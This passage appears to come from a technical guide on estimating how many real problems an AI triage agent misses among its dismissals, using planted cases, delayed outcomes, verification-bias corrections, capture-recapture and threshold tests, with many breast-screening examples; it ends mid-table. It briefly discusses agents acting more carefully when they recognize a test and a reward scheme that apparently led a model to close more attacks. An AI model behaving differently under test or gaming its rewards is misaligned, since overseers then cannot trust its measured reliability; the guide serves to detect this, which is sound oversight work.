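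A more direct check is to replay each planted case offline twice, once in its original form and once with an obvious sign of a test, such as a computer named "security-exercise-04". If the miss rate is 20% for the originals and 5% for the marked versions, the agent is more careful when it recognizes a test. The live miss rate could then be too low if the agent recognized some of the planted cases. If the rates are similar, recognition probably has little effect on this agent.

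### What planting costs a live operation

In the running example, the agent sends analysts 80 of the 100 planted cases. At ten minutes each, these take about 13 hours a month to review. That adds little to the work of reviewing the 10,000 other items analysts receive, but the 80 cases make up one in six of the items that appear to be real problems. Analysts may grow skeptical if they keep discovering that apparently serious attacks were exercises.

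Preparing realistic cases takes more time. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program like theirs needs at least two full-time employees, although the Houston lab has to make physical evidence for several kinds of analysis. Security staff can automate much of the preparation, but people still need to check and update the cases.

Analysts may also mistake a real attack for a planted one. If a planted alert uses an employee's real account while an intruder is also using it, an analyst who learns that the alert was planted might also close the alert about the intruder. MalcomVetter's former team of professional testers therefore stopped work whenever a real attacker might be present, until they had established who had done what. Planting alerts on dedicated accounts reduces the risk, but the agent may learn to recognize those accounts.

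### Tuning the agent to the planted cases

If engineers add an instruction for each planted case the agent misses, the agent may catch every familiar case without getting better at finding natural problems. Familiarity with test cases can be hard to distinguish from better detection. In the airport data, screeners' scores on projections rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the rise came from each, even though the airport had replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

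A team can check whether an agent has been tuned to reused cases by planting new cases alongside them. If the agent misses 5 of 100 reused cases but 20 of 100 new ones of the same types and difficulty, the engineers have probably tuned it to the old set. The team should then use only the new cases to estimate how many naturally occurring problems the agent misses.

The team can give engineers some of the missed cases to study and withhold the rest. Once engineers have read a case, the team can still use it to check that a later version hasn't brought back an old fault, but it should no longer count toward the miss rate.

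## Waiting for later outcomes to reveal missed problems

Some missed problems later cause damage that reveals them, as when a patient develops symptoms or a cardholder disputes a charge. These outcomes can reveal kinds of problems that nobody thought to plant in a test, and can settle cases that were ambiguous when the agent dismissed them. But they take weeks or years to arrive, and some never do.

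### From a later event back to the dismissal

A team can turn later events into a count of missed problems as follows:

1. Fix a follow-up period in advance, such as 12 months from each dismissal.
2. Collect later events from every available source. For *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer*, researchers in Spain matched screening records against cancer registries and hospital discharge data, since one source alone may be incomplete.
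3. Link each event to earlier dismissals that involve the same person, account or machine.
4. Have experts re-read the original item without knowing the outcome.
5. Reveal the outcome, and decide whether the problem already existed at the time of the dismissal.

Software can do much of the linking. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes "e-triggers", programs that hospitals use to search patient records for signs of a missed diagnosis, such as an unexpected return visit. A security team could write a script that, whenever analysts confirm a breach, lists every alert from the past year that the agent dismissed involving the same accounts and machines.

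Linking a dismissal to a later problem doesn't prove that the dismissal was a mistake. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014) traced patients admitted to hospital with a stroke back to recent emergency visits. It calls these cases "probable" misses because the linked records lack the clinical detail to show whether the first doctor made an error. Similarly, a hacked laptop may have 30 dismissed alerts, only two of which came from the attack.

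### Interval cancers

Breast screening has the most developed version of this procedure. An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. England invites women for screening every three years. For every 1,000 women screened, screening detects cancer in about nine, and about three have an interval cancer, according to the national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024).

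Not every interval cancer is a screening error. When experts re-read the old scans, about 80% show no visible cancer, 13% show signs too subtle for most readers, and 7% show a cancer that most readers would have caught. The miss rate depends heavily on which of these count:

| What counts as a miss | Misses per 1,000 women | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 3.0 | 25% |
| Cancers with any visible sign on the old scan | 0.6 | 6% |
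| Cancers that most readers would have caught | 0.2 | 2% |

The 2% measures the readers' errors, while the 25% is best understood as the failure rate of the whole program, including cancers that mammography can't show and those that grew after the scan.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used interval cancers to test an AI system in Sweden (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). From April 2021 to December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the system sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also marked suspicious areas. The AI dismissed no scans by itself, so the trial tested assisted reading rather than an agent that closes cases.

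The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
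| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, partly because the AI would save radiologists' time. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction that ecancer highlights could be due to chance.

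The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 extra cancers that screening detected in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were found in the AI group and only 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of this gap, but the rest probably means that the control group had dozens of cancers still undetected after two years. If it had as many cancers as the AI group, its sensitivity was about 62%, not the measured 74%.

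Some of those hidden cancers may never do harm. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the same trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) found 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and the researchers caution that some would never have affected the patient, so detecting more of them isn't purely a gain.

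### Why the trial needed 100,000 women

The precision of the comparison depends on the number of interval cancers, which are rare. If the two groups are about the same size and have a and b interval cancers, the 95% limits for the ratio are approximately

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 82 and 93 interval cancers, the limits are 0.65 and 1.18, as in the trial. With 10,000 women and the same rates, one group would have about eight interval cancers and the other about nine, and the limits would be roughly 0.3 and 2.3. A trial that small could not have ruled out that AI doubled the number of interval cancers.

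Lång and colleagues expected that a trial of 100,000 women would have at least an 80% chance of showing that the ratio was no higher than 1.2. Even at that size, the trial showed non-inferiority only because the AI group had somewhat fewer interval cancers. If each group had had 90, the upper limit would have been 1.34, too high to show non-inferiority.

Almost five years passed between the first woman's scan and the published results. In the meantime, the researchers watched for a serious failure by counting the cancers detected by screening. They could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only three cancers per 1,000 women, but it found 6.1. The cancer registry receives reports late, so they also checked the records of every woman called back for further tests.

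A team could copy this design by randomly assigning items to its current agent or a new version and comparing the misses that surface later. The delay would affect both versions equally, so it would not distort the ratio of their misses. But the running example has only 100 missed problems a month, or 50 for each version. If 40% of them surface within 90 days, each version would have 20 surfaced misses from each month's dismissals. If the two versions perform equally well, ruling out a 20% increase in misses takes about 230 surfaced misses per version, so the team would need nearly a year of dismissals.

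### Re-reading the original item without hindsight

A radiologist who knows where a tumor later appeared can often find a hint of it on the old scan. *Breast screening* therefore requires at least two reviewers to read the old scan independently, without seeing the diagnostic images. They then compare the old scan with the diagnostic images to check that anything they noticed was at the site of the cancer. They classify a scan as "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer was obvious and every reviewer would have called the woman back.

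Just knowing that a batch contains interval cancers can influence reviewers. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) describes a pilot study in which some reviewers knew this and others saw the same scans during routine work. The informed reviewers classified more of the scans as suspicious.

The batch should also include items that turned out to be harmless. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, asked five radiologists to re-read 239 scans without knowing the outcomes. At least two of the five marked the later cancer site as possibly abnormal on 43% of the scans from women whose cancer was found at the next screening. Scores as low as "probably benign" counted. At least two also marked something on 48% of the scans from women who remained free of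 cancer, so the 43% alone doesn't show how many cancers were missed. When the radiologists discussed the cancer cases with all the evidence available, they judged that 19% of the cancers found at the next screening had been missed.

The count also depends on how strict the rule is. English reviewers classify 7% of interval cancers as clear misses. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists put 17% of 46 interval cancers in that category, but 59% had at least a faint sign. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of 119 Swiss cases were potentially missed. These percentages reflect the definitions as much as the performance of the radiologists who read the original scans.

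For a security alert, the reviewer first judges the stored item and evidence in a mixed batch. Once the reviewer has recorded a verdict, the team reveals the later breach and classifies the dismissal:

| What the review finds | Missed problem? | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The alert came from the attack, and the evidence was clear | Yes | The agent's judgment or searches |
| The alert came from the attack, but the evidence looked ordinary | Yes | The logs and tools available to the agent |
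| The attack began later, or the alert had another cause | No | Nothing in this dismissal |

The second row counts as a miss under the running example's definition, so a blind verdict of "harmless" doesn't make the agent's dismissal correct. The blind verdict separates errors that a better agent could have avoided from those that could be avoided only with better data.

The timing of the later event also helps indicate whether the problem was missed. In a Dutch study that Houssami and Hunter cite, reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 31% of the interval cancers diagnosed in the first year after screening but only 19% of those diagnosed in the second. A longer follow-up period reveals more misses, but it also includes more problems that began after the dismissal.

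### How late outcomes arrive in other fields

A fraud detection system that approves a payment from a stolen card has dismissed a real problem. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long a payment company took to block cards after the first fraudulent payment. The company blocked 1% of the cards within an hour, 30% within a day and most within a week to ten days. Some frauds became known only when cardholders reported them weeks later.

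Until then, the records may show no sign of fraud. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft system in which every payment's fraud label starts as "false" and changes to "true" only if the bank reverses the charge after a dispute. The same default would spoil a replay, because the most recent "harmless" cases would include frauds that nobody had reported yet. A team should use payments with no reported fraud as harmless examples only after the follow-up period has ended. In payment systems, that period is commonly 120 days or more, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026).

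Solozobov also tested whether statistical monitoring could fill this gap. On a data set of about 590,000 transactions, the monitors always detected artificial changes in the make-up of the payments. They detected nothing when the payments looked the same as before but different ones were fraudulent. A fraudster who imitates ordinary customers could cause this kind of change.

**Security breaches** can take weeks or months to surface. In the cases that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers had been inside the network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, according to *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretenses. Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. A team that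 collects outcomes only from its own analysts would therefore miss many breaches.

Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool, lasted 393 days on average, but companies typically keep logs for only 90 days. When such a breach is discovered, a reviewer can judge the old dismissal only if the team stored the evidence with it. At the 8.5 gigabytes a month estimated earlier, 18 months of dismissal records would total about 150 gigabytes.

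A break-in at a US federal agency shows how a later discovery can lead back to an overlooked alert. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found that nobody had continuously reviewed the alerts from the breached agency's security software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* reports that the intruders went undetected for three weeks, although an alert on July 15 would have allowed swift containment. The alert came four days after the first break-in and nine days before the intruders got into a second server.

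When a content moderation agent wrongly leaves a post up, users may report it again or appeal. The team should count only reports that arrive after the dismissal, because an earlier report may have put the post in the queue. A reviewer also has to check each new report, since people report posts they merely dislike. How soon reports arrive depends on the audience. A popular post may be reported within minutes, while a threat in a small private group may never be reported.

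### Correcting for incomplete follow-up

If the team knows what share of misses usually surfaces within a given time, it can estimate the total:

estimated missed problems = misses surfaced so far ÷ share that surfaces by then

Suppose that 40 misses from one month of the running example have surfaced after 90 days.

| Share of misses that surfaces within 90 days | Estimated missed problems | Agent's recall |
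|---|---|---|
| 30% | 133 | 75% |
| 40% | 100 | 80% |
| 60% | 67 | 86% |
| 80% | 50 | 89% |

The same 40 early-surfacing misses could come from an agent that misses one real problem in five or one in nine, depending on what share of misses surfaces early. Even if the team knows that the share is exactly 40%, chance affects how many surface, so the estimate of 100 missed problems has a standard error of about √(40 × 0.6) ÷ 0.4, or 12. Not knowing the share is usually the larger source of error.

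The share of missed problems that have come to light can stay small for a long time. Houssami and Hunter list interval cancer rates for the UK's three-yearly screening program: 5.5 per 10,000 women in the first year, 11.3 in the second and 12.2 in the third. Only about 19% of the three-year total had been diagnosed after one year.

### Estimating the share from older months

The team estimates the share from earlier months, whose misses have had longer to surface. Suppose it is now the end of January and every miss in the running example surfaces within about a year. The table shows how many misses from four months of last year had surfaced at each age.

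| Month of dismissal | Within 90 days | Within 180 days | Within 270 days | Within 360 days | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 62 | 80 | 96 | 96 |
| April | 42 | 66 | 84 | not yet known | 101 |
| July | 40 | 67 | not yet known | not yet known | 103 |
| October | 40 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | 100 |

The team calculates how much the count grows from each age to the next, using every month for which it knows both numbers:

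- From 90 to 180 days: (62 + 66 + 67) ÷ (38 + 42 + 40) = 1.625
- From 180 to 270 days: (80 + 84) ÷ (62 + 66) = 1.28
- From 270 to 360 days: 96 ÷ 80 = 1.20

Multiplying the three factors gives 2.5, so October's 40 misses will grow to about 100. The share that surfaces within 90 days is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. Insurers use the same calculation, called the chain ladder, to estimate claims that customers have not yet filed. The last factor here is based on a single month, so a real team should use more.

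Without the correction, the latest months look best. A manager who counted the misses known at the end of January would see 96, 84, 67 and 40, and might conclude that misses had fallen by more than half since the previous January. The estimated totals show no real change. The manager can compare months without estimating anything by using a single column, such as the misses that surfaced within 90 days.

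Pooling all the misses that have surfaced so far overstates the share that surface within 90 days, because October's misses that take longer than that aren't in the data yet. In the table, 160 of the 287 pooled misses surfaced within 90 days, or 56%, which would put October's total at 72 instead of 100.

The method also assumes that misses surface as quickly now as they did last year. If the company installs better monitoring in October and the share of misses that have surfaced rises to 80%, October's 40 known misses imply a total of 50, but the old growth factors would give 100. The team should record changes in monitoring and reporting, and check whether the growth factors differ from month to month.

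### Problems that never surface

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late outcomes make an estimate lag but do not otherwise distort it, provided that neither the delay nor which outcomes arrive depends on the model's decision or the true answer. Missed problems rarely meet that condition. For example, a ransomware gang announces itself, but a spy tries to stay hidden, and a cardholder may never notice a small false charge.

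The correction can't add these cases, because the team calculates the growth factors from misses that did surface. If only half of the 100 missed problems in the running example ever surfaced, about 20 would surface within 90 days. The correction would raise that count to 50, and the agent's recall would appear to be 89% when it is actually 80%. Published figures on how long breaches last have the same gap, because they can't include intrusions that nobody has discovered.

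An independent estimate can show roughly how many missed problems later outcomes fail to reveal. Suppose nine monthly audits of 1,000 dismissals find ten misses, which suggests about 100 missed problems a month, but only 50 a month surface within a year. Roughly half may then take longer to surface or never surface. Ten misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison would still give the team reason not to treat delayed outcomes as a full count.

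Another option is to search for missed problems at regular intervals. Of the 18 scans that Moshina and colleagues' reviewers finally judged to be misses, 17 preceded cancers that radiologists found at the next routine screening, and only one preceded an interval cancer. A security team could search all its machines for intruders twice a year and trace anything it finds back to earlier dismissals.

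### When someone intervenes before the outcome

Other safeguards can stop a problem that the agent missed. If the company resets every employee's password in March, it may lock out intruders whose alerts the agent dismissed in February. Fewer of February's misses then surface, even though the agent was no more accurate that month, and the evidence of them may be gone.

Audits have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a month's dismissals include 100 missed problems, and reviewers audit 9,000 of the dismissals, find ten of the problems and stop them. Those ten won't surface later, but about 36 of the other 90 will surface within 90 days. The correction scales the 36 up to 90, and the team then has to add the ten from the audit to get 100.

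Outcomes also go missing when analysts act on the items that the agent passes to them. A payment that the bank blocks can't lead to a disputed charge, so later disputes reveal frauds that the system let through but not honest payments that it blocked. A team also can't judge its agent by comparing how often harm follows the items it passed to analysts and the items it dismissed, because the analysts may have prevented harm in the first group. The next section covers the wider problem of outcomes that are known only for some items.

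### Using old outcomes to test a new agent

By the time a year of outcomes is available, the team may have replaced the agent's model several times. The Swedish researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could run updated versions of the AI on them and compare the results with the known outcomes.

A security team can do the same with its stored dismissals, but it should also replay the real problems that the old agent caught. Suppose a new version catches 60 of the 100 problems that the old agent missed but dismisses 80 of the 400 that the old agent caught. Replaying only the 100 misses would make the new version look better. Across all 500 real problems, however, it misses 120, or 24%, compared with the old agent's 20%.

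## Correcting for dismissals that were never checked

Analysts check nearly everything an agent escalates, but only a few of its dismissals. If a team calculates the miss rate from only the checked items, it leaves out most of the misses, and the agent looks better than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias. Medical researchers have studied it since at least 1983, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal.

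### How a sensitivity of 91% became 57%

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients screened for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan and a few with a normal scan have a biopsy, which settles whether they have cancer.

| | Screened | Biopsied | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
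| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But 75% of patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only 10% of those with normal scans, so a cancer the scan missed was much less likely to be counted than one it caught.

The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result:

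- Abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 = 66.7 cancers
- Normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers

The corrected sensitivity is 66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 50), or 57%. The bias also makes false alarms look more common than they are. The share of healthy patients the scan clears is 91% after correction, compared with 58% before correction.

The same arithmetic applies to a random audit of an agent's dismissals, although these patients were not chosen for biopsy at random.

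### One miss more or less

The correction multiplies each miss found among the 40 checked patients by ten. The table shows what Cronin and Vickers calculated for different numbers of misses. The last column adds the exact 95% bound used earlier for audits, treating the 66.7 cancers among the abnormal scans as certain.

| Misses found among 40 checked | Corrected sensitivity | Could be as low as |
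|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 40% |
| 4 | 63% | 44% |
| 3 | 69% | 48% |
| 2 | 77% | 53% |
| 1 | 87% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 70% |

One patient's biopsy result can therefore change the sensitivity from 77% to 87% in a study of 500 people. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. A cervical cancer study of 435 participants reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the checked negatives had the disease. If one of them had, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

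The usual confidence intervals do little to show when an estimate is unreliable. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives the formula for the Begg-Greenes interval. With one miss in the example above, the interval's upper limit is an impossible 109%. With no misses, the formula fails because it divides by the number of misses. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the data, doesn't help in that case either, because the resamples contain no misses.

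Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. Doctors checked 10% of the 5,000, mostly those with high test scores. The test was measured by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for separating ill and healthy people perfectly. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. Bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 77% of the time.

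Checking more people solved the problem only if it found more misses. With 60% of people checked, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. This fell to 67% when the researchers still checked 60% of people but used nearly all the checks on those with high scores.

### What the correction assumes about who gets checked

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) states the key assumption that whether someone gets checked can depend on recorded information, such as test results, but must not depend directly on whether the person has the disease. Statisticians call this "missing at random", although the checks need not be random.

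A team can meet this condition with a written rule, such as reopening one in ten of the dismissals that a second score marks as suspicious and one in 100 of the rest. The team then has to correct each group separately, as in a stratified audit.

The assumption fails when analysts reopen cases on a hunch or after a complaint. The analyst may have noticed something that isn't in the logs, and a customer complains because something has gone wrong. Suppose analysts in the running example reopen 500 dismissals for these reasons and find 20 of the 100 missed problems.

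| Method | Estimated missed problems | Agent's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the checked items | 20 | 95% |
| Begg-Greenes correction | 3,600 | 10% |
| True values | 100 | 80% |

The correction assumes that real problems are as common among the other 89,500 dismissals as among the 500 that looked suspicious, so its result is even less accurate than the uncorrected figure.

This seems to have happened in a French study of a needle test for breast tumors. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) reports biopsy results for 139 tumors that had tested negative, 24 of which were cancers. Doctors usually ordered these biopsies because an examination or a scan had looked suspicious. The correction applied the same rate to the 632 negative tumors without a biopsy, which implied another 109 cancers. But of the 472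 that had follow-up, only one turned out to be cancer.

The correction lowered the test's sensitivity from 97% to 86%. El Chamieh and colleagues consider the lower figure less biased because imaging during follow-up is less reliable than a biopsy. But the follow-up would have had to miss about 80 cancers for the correction to be right, so the original 97% was probably closer to the truth.

The correction can also undercount misses. If analysts mainly recheck dismissals that are quick to confirm as harmless, the unchecked dismissals will include a higher proportion of real problems. Arifin and Yusof analyzed a heart scan given to 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom had the definitive test. The scan's sensitivity was 97.5% among the checked patients, 82% after the Begg-Greenes correction, and 71% in a model that let the chance of a check depend on the disease itself. Which of the last two is right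 can't be determined from the data, because it depends on the patients nobody checked.

Even if the assumption holds, the correction is unreliable for a group with almost no checks. In the prostate screening study that Day and colleagues analyzed, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had flagged something on his scan. The correction would apply his biopsy result to the other 220. Day and colleagues therefore recommend checking a random sample of the people who test negative.

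### Bounds without the assumption

A team can avoid the assumption by calculating the best and worst cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, 25 patients with abnormal scans and 360 with normal scans had no biopsy. If all of the 25 had cancer and none of the 360 did, the sensitivity would be 75 out of 80, or 94%, and in the opposite case 50 out of 415, or 12%.

The limits are even wider for the 500 reopened dismissals in the running example. The agent's recall could be anywhere from 0.4%, if the other 89,500 dismissals are all real problems, to 95%, if none are. No plausible queue would come close to the lower limit, so the team needs a further assumption to get a useful range.

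Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou in which the researcher states how much likelier a check is for a diseased person than for a healthy one with the same test result. For an agent's dismissals, call this ratio k. If the agent dismissed D items, and the checks found s real problems and r harmless items among them, then

missed problems = D × s ÷ (k × r + s)

| Ratio k | Estimated missed problems | Agent's recall |
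|---|---|---|
| 1 (Begg-Greenes) | 3,600 | 10% |
| 10 | 373 | 52% |
| 20 | 187 | 68% |
| 50 | 75 | 84% |
| 100 | 37 | 91% |

In the example, analysts reopened 20% of the missed problems but only 0.53% of the harmless dismissals, so the true ratio of the two rates is about 37. A team that believed the ratio was between 20 and 50 would report a recall between 68% and 84%, before allowing for chance. The team can't confirm that belief from the reopened cases, so its report should state the range and the reasons for it.

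### Estimating the unseen total from two detectors

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population when they can't see every animal. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. *Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* explains that epidemiologists use the same method to test whether disease registries are complete.

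For an agent, a second detector takes the place of the second catch. Suppose the agent in the running example reports 400 real problems, and a separate search of the company's machines finds 200, including 160 that the agent also reported.

| | Search found it | Search did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passed it on | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Agent dismissed it | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |
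| Total | 200 | 300 (estimated) | 500 (estimated) |

The agent caught 160 of the search's 200 problems, or 80%. If the two detectors are independent, it also caught about 80% of all the others, so the total is

400 × 200 ÷ 160 = 500

The two detectors found 440 different problems between them, which leaves 60 that neither found. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives Chapman's small-sample version of the formula, along with an interval. Here the interval is 473 to 526 real problems, which puts the agent's recall between 76% and 85%. A random audit would need about 22,500 reviews for similar precision.

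The calculation depends on confirmed problems and correct matches. If the search also reported 20 false alarms that the agent had rightly dismissed, the estimate would rise from 500 to 400 × 220 ÷ 160, or 550. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that wildlife researchers have the same problem with "ghost" animals. An error in a genetic sample creates an individual that researchers never catch again, which inflates the population estimate. Failing to recognize that both detectors found the same problem also inflates the estimate. If ten of the 160 matches were missed, it would rise from 500 to 533.

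### When both detectors miss the same problems

Some attacks leave so little evidence that any detector is likely to miss them. If two detectors both find the easy problems, their findings overlap more than those of independent detectors would, so the estimated total is too low. Throughout the table, the true total is 500, the agent finds 400 and the search finds 200.

| Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed by the agent | Apparent recall |
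|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 571 | 171 | 70% |
| 160 | 500 | 100 | 80% |
| 180 | 444 | 44 | 90% |
| 200 | 400 | 0 | 100% |

With 180 found by both, the interval runs from 429 to 459. It excludes the true total but is narrower than before, so it doesn't reveal the error.

The agents tested on ALERT-BENCH had this kind of overlap. Tsegai and colleagues report that all five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts and caught the same 32. Given their individual miss rates, if their mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed about nine of the same alerts and caught about four of the same alerts.

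Their data also allow a test of the method on a known total of 225 attack alerts. Direct-Prompt caught 134, the redesigned agent AIDA caught 218, and 132 were caught by both. The formula gives a total of 221, which is close to the true total, but it underestimates the number the method is meant to find, which is how many alerts both agents missed. It gives about one, when the true number is five.

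Using different models reduces the overlap in missed errors but doesn't eliminate it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by different models together found 85 of 150 known errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by the same model. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores as the mixed pair would have found more than 85. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found a similar problem in detectors of AI-written text, where the misses of two detectors from the same developer had a correlation of 0.43 on one test set.

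Dependence can also push the estimate up. If analysts send the search team only to machines without an open alert, the two groups will rarely find the same problem, and the estimated total will be too high. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that there is no way to test for either kind of dependence with only two detectors.

A third source can help. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* estimated the number of breast cancer cases from three lists. Pairing the list from medical meetings with the list from screening gave an estimate of 958 cases. Pairing each of those lists with a pathology registry gave 814 and 766. The registry showed that patients on one of the first two lists were less likely to be on the other. Merging those two lists and comparing the result with the registry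 gave 803. But a third source can't reveal problems that all three sources tend to miss.

It matters more that the detectors rely on different kinds of evidence. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to count AI agents' actions when parts of their logs were missing, in a test system where the true count was known. Two activity logs lost records during the same outages. With those two logs alone, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end raised this to 269. Both results exclude another 23 runs that had technical faults.

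In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that this final record couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time, though they were barely wider than before. A security team should therefore prefer a second detector that doesn't read the agent's logs, such as customers' fraud reports or a physical inspection of machines. Even then, the team has to judge whether the detectors are independent by looking at how they work, because the estimate won't show when it is wrong.

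### When a correction can replace a random audit

A team can use existing checks instead of a new audit if the dismissals to check were selected by a written rule based on recorded information, the rule covered every group of dismissals, and the checks found enough misses. As in an audit, about 25 misses give a relative standard error of 20%. Cronin and Vickers describe a heart study with 32 misses and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. The corrected sensitivity would have changed by only 3 percentage points, to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

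Even when checks find many misses, though, the corrected figure can be wrong if the checked cases are unrepresentative. In the heart study, doctors had checked just 97 of the 6,745 patients with negative scans, and a third of those 97 had the disease. If the doctors chose those patients because of worrying symptoms, the corrected figure of 65% could be stable but far too low.

Capture-recapture is better as a warning than as a replacement for an audit. Detectors usually share some blind spots, which makes the agent's recall look too high. If estimated recall is still low, and people have confirmed the problems and matches, the team has good reason to act. A high estimate is much weaker evidence that the agent's recall is good, unless the second "detector" is a random sample of the whole queue, judged by reliable reviewers, because random selection can't favor the problems that the agent catches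 easily.

When a team has chosen which dismissals to check based on hunches and complaints, it should count the misses found in those checks and audit a random sample of the remaining dismissals. In the running example, analysts found 20 misses among the 500 reopened dismissals. Suppose the team then audits a random 1,000 of the other 89,500 and finds no real problems. By the rule of three, there could be up to about 268 more misses among those 89,500, so the agent's recall is at least 400 ÷ 688, or 58%. Without the audit, the only lower limit on recall that required no assumptions was 0.4%.

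## Deciding how much the agent may close without review

A team can let the agent close an item it judges harmless only if the item's score passes a threshold, as AACT does, and send the rest to people. Audits and replays supply the evidence for choosing that threshold.

### Setting a limit

The team first decides how often a closure may be wrong. One approach is to compare costs. Closing an item without review is worthwhile if

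chance that the item is a real problem < cost of a review ÷ cost of a missed problem

If a review takes ten minutes and a company would spend up to 167 hours to avoid missing one problem, it should let the agent close an item without review only when the item has less than a 0.1% chance of being a real problem.

A team can also set such a limit by accident. Canale trained a small model with a reward of one point for closing a false alarm, minus one for closing an attack, and half a point for sending an attack to review. Under these rewards, closing an alert has a higher expected reward than sending it to review whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. This may be why the reinforcement training made the model close more attacks, though Canale could not test that directly.

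The score also has to differ between safer and riskier closures. Canale's fine-tuned models output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so no threshold could separate the safer answers from the riskier ones.

### Testing candidate thresholds

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that treats every threshold as unsafe until labeled cases show otherwise. For an agent's dismissals, it works as follows:

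1. Fix the limit and list the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each candidate, count the labeled cases that the agent would have closed and the real problems among them.
3. Calculate the exact upper bound on the wrong-dismissal rate, using an error level of 5% divided by the number of candidates.
4. Allow only the candidates whose bound is at or below the limit.
5. Use the allowed candidate that closes the most items. If there is none, the agent closes nothing.

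With at least 95% probability, every allowed threshold has a true wrong-dismissal rate within the limit. This guarantee holds for any model, even one with poor scores, as long as the labeled cases are a random sample of the queue the agent will face.

Suppose the team in the running example has pooled nine monthly audits, which found ten misses in 9,000 dismissals. Its limit is 0.1%, and it considers four thresholds for the agent's confidence that an item is harmless.

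| Minimum confidence | Audited items closed | Misses | Bound at 5% | Bound at 1.25% (5% ÷ 4) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
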